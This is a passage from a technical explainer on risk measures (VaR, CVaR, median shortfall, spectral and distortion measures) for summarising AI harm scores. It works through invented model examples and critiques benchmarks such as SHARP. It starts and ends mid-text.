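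Moving probability around entirely above the quantile, or entirely below it, doesn't change VaR. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021), which studies a family of measures that includes VaR, calls this property *locality*. Model A has a VaR of 1 at level 0.95. If all its harmless outputs changed to harm 0.9, its mean would rise from 0.08 to 0.908, but its VaR would still be 1. A low VaR therefore doesn't show that the typical output is harmless or that the worst outputs are mild.

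Publishing exceedance rates at several thresholds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the highest threshold is 10, the rates are the same whether the worst outputs score 50 or 500.

### When the measure becomes the target

If developers train a model to meet a VaR limit, the harm that VaR leaves out may grow. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2019) studies this in a financial setting. An investor must raise a certain sum by taking on possible losses, and chooses the position with the lowest risk according to an estimated market model, which is never quite right. The paper calls a risk measure *robust* in this setting if a small error in the market model causes only a small error in the measured risk of the chosen position.

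Embrechts and colleagues examined three problems, and VaR failed in all of them. If losses have no limit, an investor can lower VaR indefinitely by putting ever larger losses into the part of the tail that VaR leaves out, so no best position exists. If losses have a fixed ceiling, the best position has only two outcomes: the largest permitted loss with probability 1 − α, and a small loss otherwise. Any increase in the probability of the large loss then makes VaR jump to the ceiling. Embrechts and colleagues suggest that this can explain why the strategies of many large banks failed before the financial crisis.

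Expected shortfall (CVaR) was generally robust in the same problems. The best positions can look much the same as under VaR, with a large loss in the tail, but CVaR already includes the size of that loss. Suppose a model does harm 50 on 4.9 percent of outputs and harm 1 on the rest. If a slight change in users raises the 4.9 percent to 5.1, VaR at level 0.95 jumps from 1 to 50, while CVaR rises only from 49.02 to 50.

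In finance, expected shortfall can also lose its robustness when errors in the model allow infinite average losses, though this can't happen on a harm scale with a maximum. VaR became robust in one investment problem when the investor minimized its worst value over all models close to the estimate. This added a safety margin around the jump, but the chosen position still had a small probability of a large loss.

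The theorems don't carry over directly, because a developer can't choose a model's harms as freely as an investor chooses a portfolio, but the incentive does. A developer who trained a model to lower its elicitation rate in Bloom would gain by turning a 7 into a 6, but not by turning a 10 into a 7. If making the model more useful also made it more harmful, the easiest way to meet the limit might be to let the outputs allowed over the threshold get much worse.

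Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tuned models on data that included harmful examples, using a VaR limit to try to preserve the models' earlier safe behavior. For each of a set of safe answers, they used the rise in the model's training loss to measure how much less likely the model became to give it. The limit allowed the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5 percent of the answers, which corresponds to a VaR level of 0.95.

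Training adjusts a model step by step along the slope of some function, but a count of violations is flat except where an answer crosses the threshold, so it has no useful slope. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replaced the count with a ramp that is never below it. If d is the amount by which an answer gets worse, the ramp is max(1 + 10(d − 0.1), 0), which simplifies to 10 × max(d, 0). Keeping the average of the ramp at or below 0.05 means keeping the average of max(d, 0) at or below 0.005. The 5 percent limit then holds, because if more than 5 percent of the answers got worse by more than 0.1, the average of max(d, 0) would be above 0.005.

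Severity counts again under this rule, because an answer that gets worse by 1 uses up ten times as much of the allowance as one that gets worse by 0.1. With these settings, the method controls an average in which improvements on some answers can't offset losses on others, although Entesari and Fazlyab present it as an alternative to controlling the average. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier defences, including when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. That result supports the ramp but is little evidence about a pure VaR limit.

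### Order without distance

The main argument for VaR is that it needs only an ordering of harms. A judge may be able to say that dangerous medical advice is worse than an insult, but not that it is fifty times as bad. If the developer changes the label on Model B's harm from 50 to 5, the outputs are the same and the harm is still worse than Model A's.

| Summary | Model A | Model B, harm labelled 50 | Model B, harm labelled 5 |
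|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.99 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 0.9995 | 1 | 50 | 5 |

Under CVaR, Model A is safer with the first label and Model B with the second. Under VaR, Model B is safer at level 0.99 and Model A at level 0.9995, whichever label the developer uses. The level still affects the ranking, but choosing it is a decision about frequency, which a developer can discuss without putting a number on severity.

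Real test results show the same effect. Abhishek and colleagues describe their harm scores as "ordinally meaningful", meaning that only their order carries information, but then average them. On their 0–1 scale, Gemini-2.5-Pro had a slightly higher CVaR at 0.95 than Qwen3-235B (0.971 against 0.967), but on their logarithmic scale it had a slightly lower one (3.868 against 3.895). The logarithm keeps every score in the same order, so the change of scale alone reversed the ranking. Chance could account for either gap, but more data would not show which scale is right.

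*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that, on leaderboards in general, treating ordered categories as evenly spaced can reverse comparisons, and that collecting more scores can't correct the error. The paper recommends a statistical model that estimates each judge's severity and the distances between neighbouring scores. This is better than assuming even spacing, but the estimated distances describe how judges use the scale. A wide gap between 8 and 9 might mean only that judges are reluctant to give a 9.

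The checks Gupta and colleagues ran on Bloom suit a threshold measure. They compared judge models with human ratings of 40 conversations using Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, and the best judge reached 0.86. Because they report results by threshold, they cared more about agreement at the extremes than about matching the whole distribution. But an exceedance rate also depends on the scores themselves. A lenient judge giving a 6 to every conversation that deserved a 7 would keep most of the order and still lower the elicitation rate.

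VaR is insensitive to both labels and severity because it uses only the order of the scores. It stays the same whether Model B's harm changes from 50 to 5 because of a new scale or from 50 to 500 because the outputs got worse. That is appropriate if the scores are only ranks, but if they count something real, such as patients injured, VaR leaves out information that the developer has.

### Why only quantiles are left

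If only the order of harms matters, quantiles are nearly the only choice of measure. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved that quantiles are the only summaries that satisfy three axioms. The first is *ordinal covariance*, which means that applying a strictly increasing, continuous function to every score changes the summary by the same function. The second is monotonicity, which means that raising the probability of exceeding every threshold can't lower the summary. The third is a technical continuity condition.

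*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) reduces the three axioms to one. For every continuous relabelling that never reverses the order of two scores, including those that merge neighbouring scores, the summary of the relabelled scores must equal the relabelled summary. Among law-invariant summaries, only quantiles meet this requirement, and monotonicity follows from it.

Model A shows why the mean fails. Its scores are 0 and 1, and its mean is 0.08. A relabelling that keeps 0 and 1 fixed but moves 0.08 to 0.5 changes none of the scores, so the mean is still 0.08, but the axiom requires it to be 0.5. The same argument rules out any summary that falls in a gap between the scores that occur. The rest of the proof shows that the summary must be the quantile at the same level for every distribution.

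The maximum is the quantile at level 1, and it is the only quantile that is subadditive. Lower quantiles are not, as in the example of the two assistants. A developer who wants a measure that is both coherent and independent of the scale therefore has to use the worst case.

### Median shortfall

Kou and Peng respond to the complaint that VaR leaves out the tail by using VaR at a higher level. They define *median shortfall* at level α as the median of the worst 1 − α share of losses, whereas CVaR is the mean. Half of the tail lies above its median, so median shortfall at level α equals VaR at level (1 + α)/2. For example, median shortfall at level 0.95 is VaR at level 0.975. For the ten invented outputs at level 0.8, the worst two score 3 and 10. Median shortfall is VaR at level 0.9, which is 3, while CVaR is 6.5.

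Kou and Peng's main theorem gives a reason to prefer value at risk (VaR). A measure is *elicitable* if some penalty for wrong forecasts is lowest on average when the forecast is the true value of the measure. For VaR at level 0.95, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit a harm score is above the forecast and 0.05 for each unit it is below. Two teams that predict the VaR of next month's outputs can then compare their average penalties, and the lower one indicates the better forecast. Kou and Peng start from five axioms, including monotonicity and law invariance, that come mostly from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Among the measures that satisfy all five, only VaR and the mean are elicitable.

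CVaR is elicitable only together with VaR, and Kou and Peng show that a penalty for the pair can mislead. In their example, a bank that understates its CVaR by up to 45 percent gets a better score than a benchmark that states it correctly. But the benchmark understates VaR by the same proportion, so the example compares one error with another.

Median shortfall also shifts less than CVaR when the assumed shape of the tail changes. Kou and Peng acknowledge that it ignores the size of losses above its threshold, but point out that CVaR has a similar limitation, because it can stay the same while a loss grows larger and rarer. For example, if Model B did harm 500 on 0.01 percent of outputs instead of harm 50 on 0.1 percent, its CVaR at 0.99 would still be 5. However, CVaR does reflect Model B's tail, whereas median shortfall at level 0.99 is 0 for both versions.

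They also argue that a risk measure shouldn't be too sensitive to the tail. Anyone walking down a street has a tiny chance of dying in an accident. If death counts as an infinite loss, expected shortfall is infinite, and by that measure the person should never go out. The example shows that infinite scores don't work with averages, but it is a less convincing reason to leave out rare harms with finite scores, particularly for a service that answers a million prompts a day.

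Median shortfall captures Model B's harm at levels above 0.998, where it becomes 50. This is equivalent to VaR at levels above 0.999. But the developer would have to know roughly how rare the harm was to choose such a level, and nobody knows that about a harm that no test has yet produced.

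## The average of the worst cases: conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm across the worst cases, whereas value at risk is the smallest harm among them. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, thought it strange that banks asked about the minimum more than anything else, when the natural question is how large the loss is on average.

### Averaging over the tail

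CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles above α:

CVaR_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from α to 1.

The integral adds up VaR at every level from α to 1, and dividing by 1 − α turns the sum into an average. For the ten invented outputs, VaR is 3 between levels 0.8 and 0.9, and 10 between levels 0.9 and 1. CVaR at level 0.8 is therefore (0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 6.5, the average score of the two worst outputs.

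Sometimes the tail ends partway through an output. At level 0.75 it contains two and a half of the ten outputs, so one of the outputs with harm 1 counts by half, and CVaR is (10 + 3 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 5.4. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, write the general case as a weighted average:

CVaR = λ × VaR + (1 − λ) × (mean of the scores above VaR), where λ = (F(VaR) − α) / (1 − α).

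λ is the fraction of the tail made up of outputs whose harm equals VaR. For Model B at level 0.95, VaR is 0 and F(0) is 0.999, so λ = 0.049 / 0.05 = 0.98. Harmless outputs fill 98 percent of the tail and outputs with harm 50 fill the other 2 percent, so CVaR is 0.02 × 50 = 1. In Model A, every output in the tail has harm 1, so its CVaR is also 1.

At level 0, CVaR is the mean, and as the level approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. Rockafellar calls the mean "feeble" and the maximum "severely conservative" as measures of risk, and CVaR falls between them at intermediate levels. CVaR also changes continuously with the level, which Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, count as an advantage because a small change in the level can't change the result dramatically. Model B's VaR jumps from 0 to 50 as the level passes 0.999, while its CVaR rises continuously,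 reaching 25 at level 0.998 and 50 at 0.999.

### CVaR as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that gives CVaR without first finding VaR:

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / (1 − α).

Here t is a trial threshold, and E[max(X − t, 0)] is the average amount by which scores exceed it, counting scores below t as 0. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second in proportion to the share of outputs above t. If that share is more than 1 − α, the second term changes more and the total falls; if it is less, the total rises. The total is therefore smallest when t equals VaR, where the formula adds the average excess in the tail to the threshold.

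For the ten outputs at level 0.8, t = 0 gives 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 and t = 1 gives 1 + 1.1 / 0.2 = 6.5. Every t from 1 to 3 also gives 6.5, and t = 10 gives 10. The lower end of the range from 1 to 3 is the VaR, which is 1.

CVaR is the minimum over t, so any t gives an upper bound on it. The ramp that Entesari and Fazlyab used to preserve safe behavior during fine-tuning gives such a bound, with t = 0. They kept the average of max(d, 0) at or below 0.005, where d is the amount by which an answer got worse. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.1, so their method also kept the CVaR of d at level 0.95 at or below 0.1. This is stricter than the VaR limit they set out to enforce.

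The formula is also convenient for optimization. On a sample of scores, it is a convex, piecewise-linear function of t. When the losses are also convex in the decisions, as in many portfolio problems, adjusting the decisions and t together is guaranteed to find the lowest CVaR. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so it lacks that guarantee, but the formula still provides a gradient for training, unlike a count of violations.

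Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps, but harm distributions nearly always have a large one at 0. Their follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses, which covers harm scores.

### Why CVaR is coherent

CVaR satisfies three of the four axioms because every quantile satisfies them and averaging preserves them. Subadditivity needs a separate proof. Suppose a test has 100 cases, each with a privacy score X and a medical score Y, and the tail is the worst five cases. Take the five cases with the highest total X + Y. Their X scores can't add up to more than the five highest X scores, and the same is true of Y. The average of the five totals, which is the CVaR of X + Y, is therefore at most the CVaR of X plus the CVaR of Y. Acerbi and Tasche give this proof for samples. Their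 later paper proves the result in general by giving each case a weight between 0 and 1, so that a tied score can count in part.

The customer-service and coding assistants violate subadditivity under VaR but satisfy it under CVaR. Each has a 4 percent chance per day of causing harm 10, so its CVaR at level 0.95 is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. Their total harm is 20 on 0.16 percent of days and 10 on another 7.68 percent, so the CVaR of the total is (0.0016 × 20 + 0.0484 × 10) / 0.05 = 10.32, less than the 16 from adding their separate CVaRs.

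Acerbi and Tasche proposed calling a statistic a risk measure only if it is coherent, and compared measuring risk with an incoherent statistic to measuring temperature with a barometer. This is too strict for harm, because two of the conditions for coherence, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, are partly matters of convenience there.

### Making the worst cases more common

Every coherent measure is the largest average harm over some set of reweightings of the test cases. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that makes no case more than 1/(1 − α) times as common as it was in the test. At α = 0.95, the limit is 20 times.

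The worst such reweighting makes the most harmful case 20 times as common, then the next most harmful, and so on until the weights add up to 1. That happens once it has covered the worst 5 percent of cases, so the rest get zero weight and the reweighted average is the average over that 5 percent. In Model B, the harmful outputs go from 0.1 to 2 percent of the total, which gives a mean of 1. In Model A, making the harmful outputs 12.5 times as common is enough for every output to have harm 1, so the mean is also 1.

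This gives a developer a way to choose the level. If no kind of case will be more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, CVaR at level 1 − 1/k is an upper bound on the expected harm in deployment. In the family health app described earlier, the diet and painkiller questions were 2.5 times as common as in the test, and no other prompt was more common than in the test. The matching level is 0.6, where CVaR is (10 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3.75, above the app's expected harm of 3.375. A developer who can only say that no kind of case will be more than 1,000 times as common needs level 0.999.

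The bound can be far too cautious, because a case is a prompt together with one sampled answer. A new group of users can change how often a prompt arrives, but not how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to it. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 20 attempts, even users who sent only that prompt would get a harmful answer 5 percent of the time. CVaR over outputs can treat them as if they got one every time.

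*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) avoids this problem by reweighting only chosen attributes of the input. It estimates the model's average loss for each kind of input, then looks for the subpopulation with the highest average loss. It gives an upper confidence bound on the estimate and illustrates the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### A shortcut that fails when scores tie

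CVaR equals the mean of the scores at or above VaR when scores vary continuously. It is often described this way without that condition, and SHARP, a test of social harm by Abhishek and colleagues, defines it as this mean. The description can be wrong when scores tie, and harm scores often tie, mostly at 0.

| Summary at level 0.95 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of scores at or above VaR (the shortcut) | 1 | 0.05 |
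| CVaR | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of scores strictly above VaR | No such scores | 50 |

Model B has a VaR of 0, and every output scores at least 0, so the shortcut returns the mean of all the outputs. A developer using it would conclude that Model B was twenty times safer than Model A in the tail, although the two have the same CVaR. Raising the level doesn't help until it passes 0.999, where the shortcut jumps from 0.05 to 50. Leaving out the outputs equal to the VaR, as in the last row, is no better, because it gives the average severity of the harmful outputs however rare they are.

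The shortcut also fails subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two bonds that never default together, and a similar example works for harm. Suppose 4 percent of outputs cause privacy harm of 10 and a different 4 percent cause medical harm of 10. At level 0.95, the shortcut gives 0.4 for each kind of harm but 10 for the total, because VaR is 0 for each kind and 10 for the total. CVaR gives 8 for each kind and 10 for the total.

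The word "conditional" encourages the mistake, since it suggests an average over outputs that meet some condition. No condition on the score selects exactly the worst 5 percent of Model B's outputs, because nearly all of them are tied at 0. Acerbi and Tasche therefore prefer the name expected shortfall.

The correct calculation for a sample of n scores is to add up the highest n(1 − α), counting the last one in part if necessary, and divide by n(1 − α). For SHARP's 901 prompts, that means the worst 45 prompts and 5 percent of the 46th. The shortcut of averaging every score at or above VaR includes all 46, which makes almost no difference. Abhishek and colleagues report that 5.11 percent of scores were at or above VaR, which is the 46 prompts per model expected without ties. On a test where at least 95 percent of answers score 0, VaR would be 0 and the shortcut would return the mean of all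 the scores.

### When CVaR is the mean in other units

Suppose no more than 1 − α of a model's outputs do any harm. This is the *sparse harm* case. The worst 1 − α of outputs then include every harmful one, so the total harm in the tail is the total harm overall, and

CVaR_α(X) = E[X] / (1 − α).

For any distribution of nonnegative harm scores, CVaR is at most E[X] / (1 − α), because the tail can't contain more than the total harm. It reaches this limit only when harm is sparse, meaning that at most a fraction 1 − α of outputs score above zero. At level 0.95, CVaR is then exactly 20 times the mean. If a judge never gives a score below 0.1, and at most a fraction 1 − α of outputs score higher than that, translation invariance gives CVaR = 0.1 + (E[X] − 0.1) / (1 − α), which still rises and falls with the mean.

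CVaR therefore ranks two models with sparse harm in the same order as the mean does. It can reverse the order only if the model with the higher mean does harm in more than a fraction 1 − α of its outputs. Models A and B are an example of this reversal.

| Level | CVaR of Model A | CVaR of Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.08 | 0.05 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.10 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | B |
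| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0.99 | 1 | 5 | A |
| 0.999 | 1 | 50 | A |

Up to level 0.92, the tail includes every harmful output from both models, so each model's CVaR is its mean harm multiplied by the same number. Above 0.92, Model A's tail contains only outputs of harm 1, and its CVaR stops rising. Model B's CVaR keeps rising and overtakes Model A's at 0.95. If Model A caused harm of 1 on only 4 percent of outputs, its mean of 0.04 would be below Model B's, and it would be safer by this measure at every level.

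Well-behaved models are usually in the sparse case on ordinary prompts. A model that earns the top AILuminate grade breaks the rules in fewer than 0.1 percent of responses. If all its other responses score 0, its CVaR at any level α up to 0.999 is its mean divided by 1 − α, so a safety report that gives the mean adds no information by also giving CVaR at level 0.95. Angell and colleagues offer their estimates of the probability of a harmful output as a guide to deployment decisions. In the sparse case, a developer who has that probability needs only the average severity of the harmful outputs to calculate CVaR, because the mean is the product of the two.

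CVaR is worth computing only when the judge grades severity. With yes/no scores, it adds no information beyond the violation rate. If a share p of outputs violate a rule, CVaR is p / (1 − α), capped at 1. At level α = 0.95, a model with a violation rate of 2 percent has a CVaR of 0.4, but models with rates of 6 and 40 percent both have a CVaR of 1.

To learn something that the mean doesn't show, a developer has to set 1 − α below the rate of harm in at least one of the models. If the models do harm in one output in a thousand, α has to be above 0.999, so a test needs a great many outputs to include any from the tail.

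Choosing provocative prompts also raises the level. Suppose the prompts in a test make up 1 percent of real traffic and the model is harmless on the other 99 percent. The worst 5 percent of the test is then the worst 0.05 percent of the traffic, so CVaR at level 0.95 on the test is CVaR at level 0.9995 on the traffic. Two test results labeled "CVaR at 0.95" can therefore correspond to very different levels on real traffic.

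### SHARP: eleven models compared by their tails

SHARP, published in January 2026, tests the less sparse case, because all of its 901 prompts are socially sensitive, and many come from earlier tests of bias. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded one answer per prompt from each tested model, with that model's name hidden.

The judges answered yes/no questions and rated severity from 1 to 10 on four dimensions: bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (factual soundness). Abhishek and colleagues combined these grades into one score in several steps.

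1. For each judge and dimension, they combined the grades into a number from 0 to 1, mostly with a root mean square, which gives extra weight to high grades. For bias they also chose fixed weights, such as 65 percent for intensity and 35 percent for the number of groups affected, which they describe as preferences that others could set differently.
2. They combined the three judges with a formula that falls between the average and the maximum. If two judges give 0 and one gives 1, the result is 0.78.
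3. They combined the four dimensions as H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k), where the letters stand for the four scores. This would be the probability of at least one failure if the scores were probabilities of independent failures, though the authors don't claim that they are.
4. They took L = −ln(1 − H), which spreads out scores close to 1. Four scores of 0.5 give H = 0.94 and L = 2.8, while a single score of 0.9 gives H = 0.9 and L = 2.3.

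A score of exactly 1 would make the logarithm infinite, so they added a millionth inside it, which caps each dimension's contribution at 13.8. The cap is arbitrary, and a smaller constant would raise the tail averages of any model with answers at the top of the scale.

The table gives the mean of L, its CVaR at level 0.95 and the 95 percent interval for CVaR. The last column is the share of a model's total score that comes from its worst 5 percent of prompts, calculated as 0.05 × CVaR / mean.

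| Model | Mean | CVaR at 0.95 | Interval for CVaR | Share in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.157 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 | 54% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 | 38% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.747 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 | 30% |
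| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 | 22% |
| Mistral-Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 | 19% |

The intervals come from a *bootstrap*. The researchers drew 901 prompts at random from the original 901, allowing repeats, recalculated every model's CVaR on the draw, and repeated this 10,000 times. Comparing the models in pairs on the same draws, they could separate 44 of the 55 pairs. They recommend grouping the models into tiers and say a developer can treat models within a tier as interchangeable. The intervals form three non-overlapping groups: Claude-Sonnet-4.5 alone, the five models from Gemini-1.5-Pro to GPT-4o, and the remaining five. The intervals for the mean separate the models slightly better, since they also separate the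 two Llama models from the rest of the last group.

### How much the tail changed

The paper's table does not fully support its case for CVaR. According to the abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no pair in the table does. Wherever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The appendix presents GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip", but they rank seventh and eighth, respectively, by both mean and CVaR, and their CVaRs could not be distinguished in the bootstrap.

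Ranking the models by the mean instead of by CVaR at 0.95 reversed only one pair, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, whose intervals overlap on both measures. Changing the CVaR level to 0.90 or 0.975 also reversed one pair, so the mean agrees with CVaR at 0.95 as well as CVaR at neighboring levels does. Dropping either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel of judges had a larger effect, reversing three pairs. Both judges were also among the models under test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest.

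Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a CVaR limit and rejecting every model above it. For these eleven models, a limit on the mean could admit the same models in all but one case. For example, a CVaR limit of 4 and a mean limit of 0.6 both admit the first five models in the table. The exception is a CVaR limit between 3.50 and 3.78, which would admit Gemini-1.5-Pro but not Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

The ratio of highest to lowest is only 5.0 for CVaR, compared with 13.7 for the mean, because the models differ in how much of their total score comes from their worst 5 percent of prompts (last column of the table). That share is more than half for Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and under a fifth for Llama-3.1-405B, which does badly on many more prompts. If all of a model's harm were in its worst 5 percent of prompts, the share would be 100 percent and CVaR at 0.95 would be 20 times the mean. CVaR will get closer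 to that multiple as models improve if safer models continue to have a larger share of their harm in the tail. Some of the pattern may come from the logarithmic scale, and some low scores may come from refusals, which the test doesn't distinguish from good answers.

Across all prompts, the average correlations between the four dimensions' scores range from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model. In the worst 5 percent, the correlations drop to between 0.01 and 0.48, which the authors take as support for combining the dimensions as if they were nearly independent. But they selected those prompts by total score. Among prompts with a high total, one that scores low on bias must score high on something else, so the selection itself lowers the correlations, a problem that applies to any study of a tail.

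The tail revealed more about the kind of harm than about the ranking. Epistemic reliability had the worst average of the four dimensions for every model. In the worst 5 percent of prompts, however, bias contributed the most to L for eight of the eleven models, and as much as 43.5 percent of the total for Llama-3.3-70B. The logarithm doesn't explain this, because bias also had the highest CVaR for nine models on the original 0–1 scale. A developer who looked only at averages would have worked on factual errors first, even though bias contributed more to the most harmful answers of most models.

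## Weighting the whole distribution: spectral and distortion measures

CVaR at level 0.95 gives every output in the worst 5 percent the same weight and every other output no weight at all. A *spectral measure* lets the weight change gradually across the whole distribution:

ρ(X) = ∫ φ(u) × VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The function φ, called the spectrum, is the weight on the quantile at level u. On a finite test, the measure is the sum of the sorted scores, each multiplied by its weight. If φ(u) = 2u, φ rises from 0 for the least harmful outputs to 2 for the worst. The four harmful outputs in the invented set of ten then have weights of 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19, so the measure is 0.13 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.17 × 3 + 0.19 × 10 = 2.69. The mean, which gives each output a weight of 0.1, is 1.5.

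### Weights that never fall

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, sum to one, and never fall as harm rises. If some quantile had a negative weight, making the outputs there more harmful would lower the measured risk, which breaks monotonicity. If the weights summed to 2, adding harm c to every output would raise the risk by 2c, which breaks translation invariance.

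The third condition comes from subadditivity. Acerbi's proof uses two harms and four cases, and the middle two cases rank in opposite orders for the two harms. In the numerical version below, all four cases are equally likely.

| Case | Privacy harm | Medical harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose the weights, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so the weight falls between the second score and the third. The privacy risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.7. The medical scores in order are 0, 1, 2 and 5, which gives 2.3. The total has risk 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.2, more than the 5.0 that subadditivity allows. The excess comes from the medical harm of 2, which ranks third among the medical scores and has weight 0.2 there, but belongs to the second-ranked case in the total, where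 the weight is 0.4.

This can't happen if the weights never fall as the scores rise. Pairing the largest scores with the largest weights gives the largest possible weighted sum, so ordering by the total can't give a harm a larger weighted sum than ordering by that harm's own scores.

VaR fails the third condition because its weight is an infinitely tall spike at one level and drops to zero just above it. The average of the quantiles between 0.85 and 0.95, which some work on AI systems uses as a risk measure, also fails because its weight falls from 10 to 0 at level 0.95.

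Acerbi writes about profits, so the worst outcomes are the lowest ones and the weights decrease as profit rises. A coherent measure of harm also "assigns bigger weights to worse cases", but the worst cases are then the highest scores. A developer who applied Acerbi's formula for the worst 5 percent directly to harm scores would average the 5 percent of outputs with the least harm, and would get 0 for both Model A and Model B.

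### Distorted probabilities

Insurance mathematicians came to the same family from another direction. Acerbi notes that their literature already had a very similar theorem in 1995, before the four axioms of coherence were published. Their starting point is that the mean of a nonnegative score is the area under its exceedance rates:

E[X] = ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from 0 upwards.

A *distortion measure* changes each exceedance rate before taking the area:

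ρ(X) = ∫ g(P(X > x)) dx.

The distortion g is a nondecreasing function that maps probabilities to probabilities, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The calculation is short for models with only one level of harm. Model A exceeds every score from 0 up to 1 on 8 percent of outputs, so its risk is g(0.08). Model B exceeds every score from 0 up to 50 on 0.1 percent of outputs, so its risk is 50 × g(0.001).

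The weight on the quantile at level u is the slope of g at 1 − u. The weights therefore never fall with u exactly when the slope of g never rises with the exceedance rate, meaning g is *concave*. *Systemic Risk* (2019) credits Wirch and Hardy (2001) with the theorem that a distortion measure is coherent exactly when g is concave. The spectral measures are the distortion measures whose g is both concave and continuous (*Dynamic Reinsurance in Discrete Time Minimizing the Insurer's Cost of Capital*, 2020). Continuity excludes only the maximum and mixtures that contain it, because a concave distortion (*New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics*, 2015) can jump only at 0. The maximum's distortion jumps there from 0 to 1, which puts all the weight on the worst outcome.

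The next table traces the shape of five weightings by giving the weight at four quantiles.

| Measure | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 0.98 | At 0.999 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat line |
| VaR at 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Spike at 0.95 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Step at 0.95 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | Step on a raised floor |
| Wang transform, parameter 0.7 | 0.78 | 1.92 | 3.30 | 6.81 | Curve that rises without limit |

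The same five measures have these distortions and give these values for the two models.

| Measure | g(s) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | s | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 0 up to s = 0.05, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 20s, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.99 | Average of s and 100s, the latter capped at 1 | 0.54 | 2.525 |
| Wang transform, parameter 0.7 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + 0.7) | 0.24 | 0.42 |

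The half-and-half measure averages the mean and the CVaR at 0.99. For Model A, these are 0.08 and 1, which average to 0.54. For Model B, they are 0.05 and 5, which average to 2.525. Model B's score is almost five times Model A's because Model B's CVaR is larger. Including the mean keeps the measure sensitive to common, mild harm. If Model A's harmful share doubled to 16 percent, its CVaR at 0.99 would still be 1, but the half-and-half measure would rise from 0.54 to 0.58.

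The *Wang transform*, which comes from insurance pricing, replaces each exceedance rate p with Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With λ = 0.7, a rate of 8 percent triples to 24 percent, while a rate of 0.1 percent grows more than eightfold, to 0.84 percent. A larger λ gives more weight to rare harm. At λ = 0 the measure equals the mean and Model B ranks as safer, but above about 0.31 Model A does.

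*Modeling Risk and Return using Dirichlet Process Prior* (2018) favors the Wang transform over CVaR, partly because CVaR's distortion is flat over part of its range. If all of Model A's harmless outputs changed to harm 0.9, its CVaR at 0.95 would stay at 1, but the Wang measure would rise from 0.24 to 0.92. However, CVaR's distortion is the smallest concave one that is never below VaR's, so any coherent distortion measure less strict than CVaR sometimes falls below VaR at the same level.

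### Everything from mixtures of CVaR

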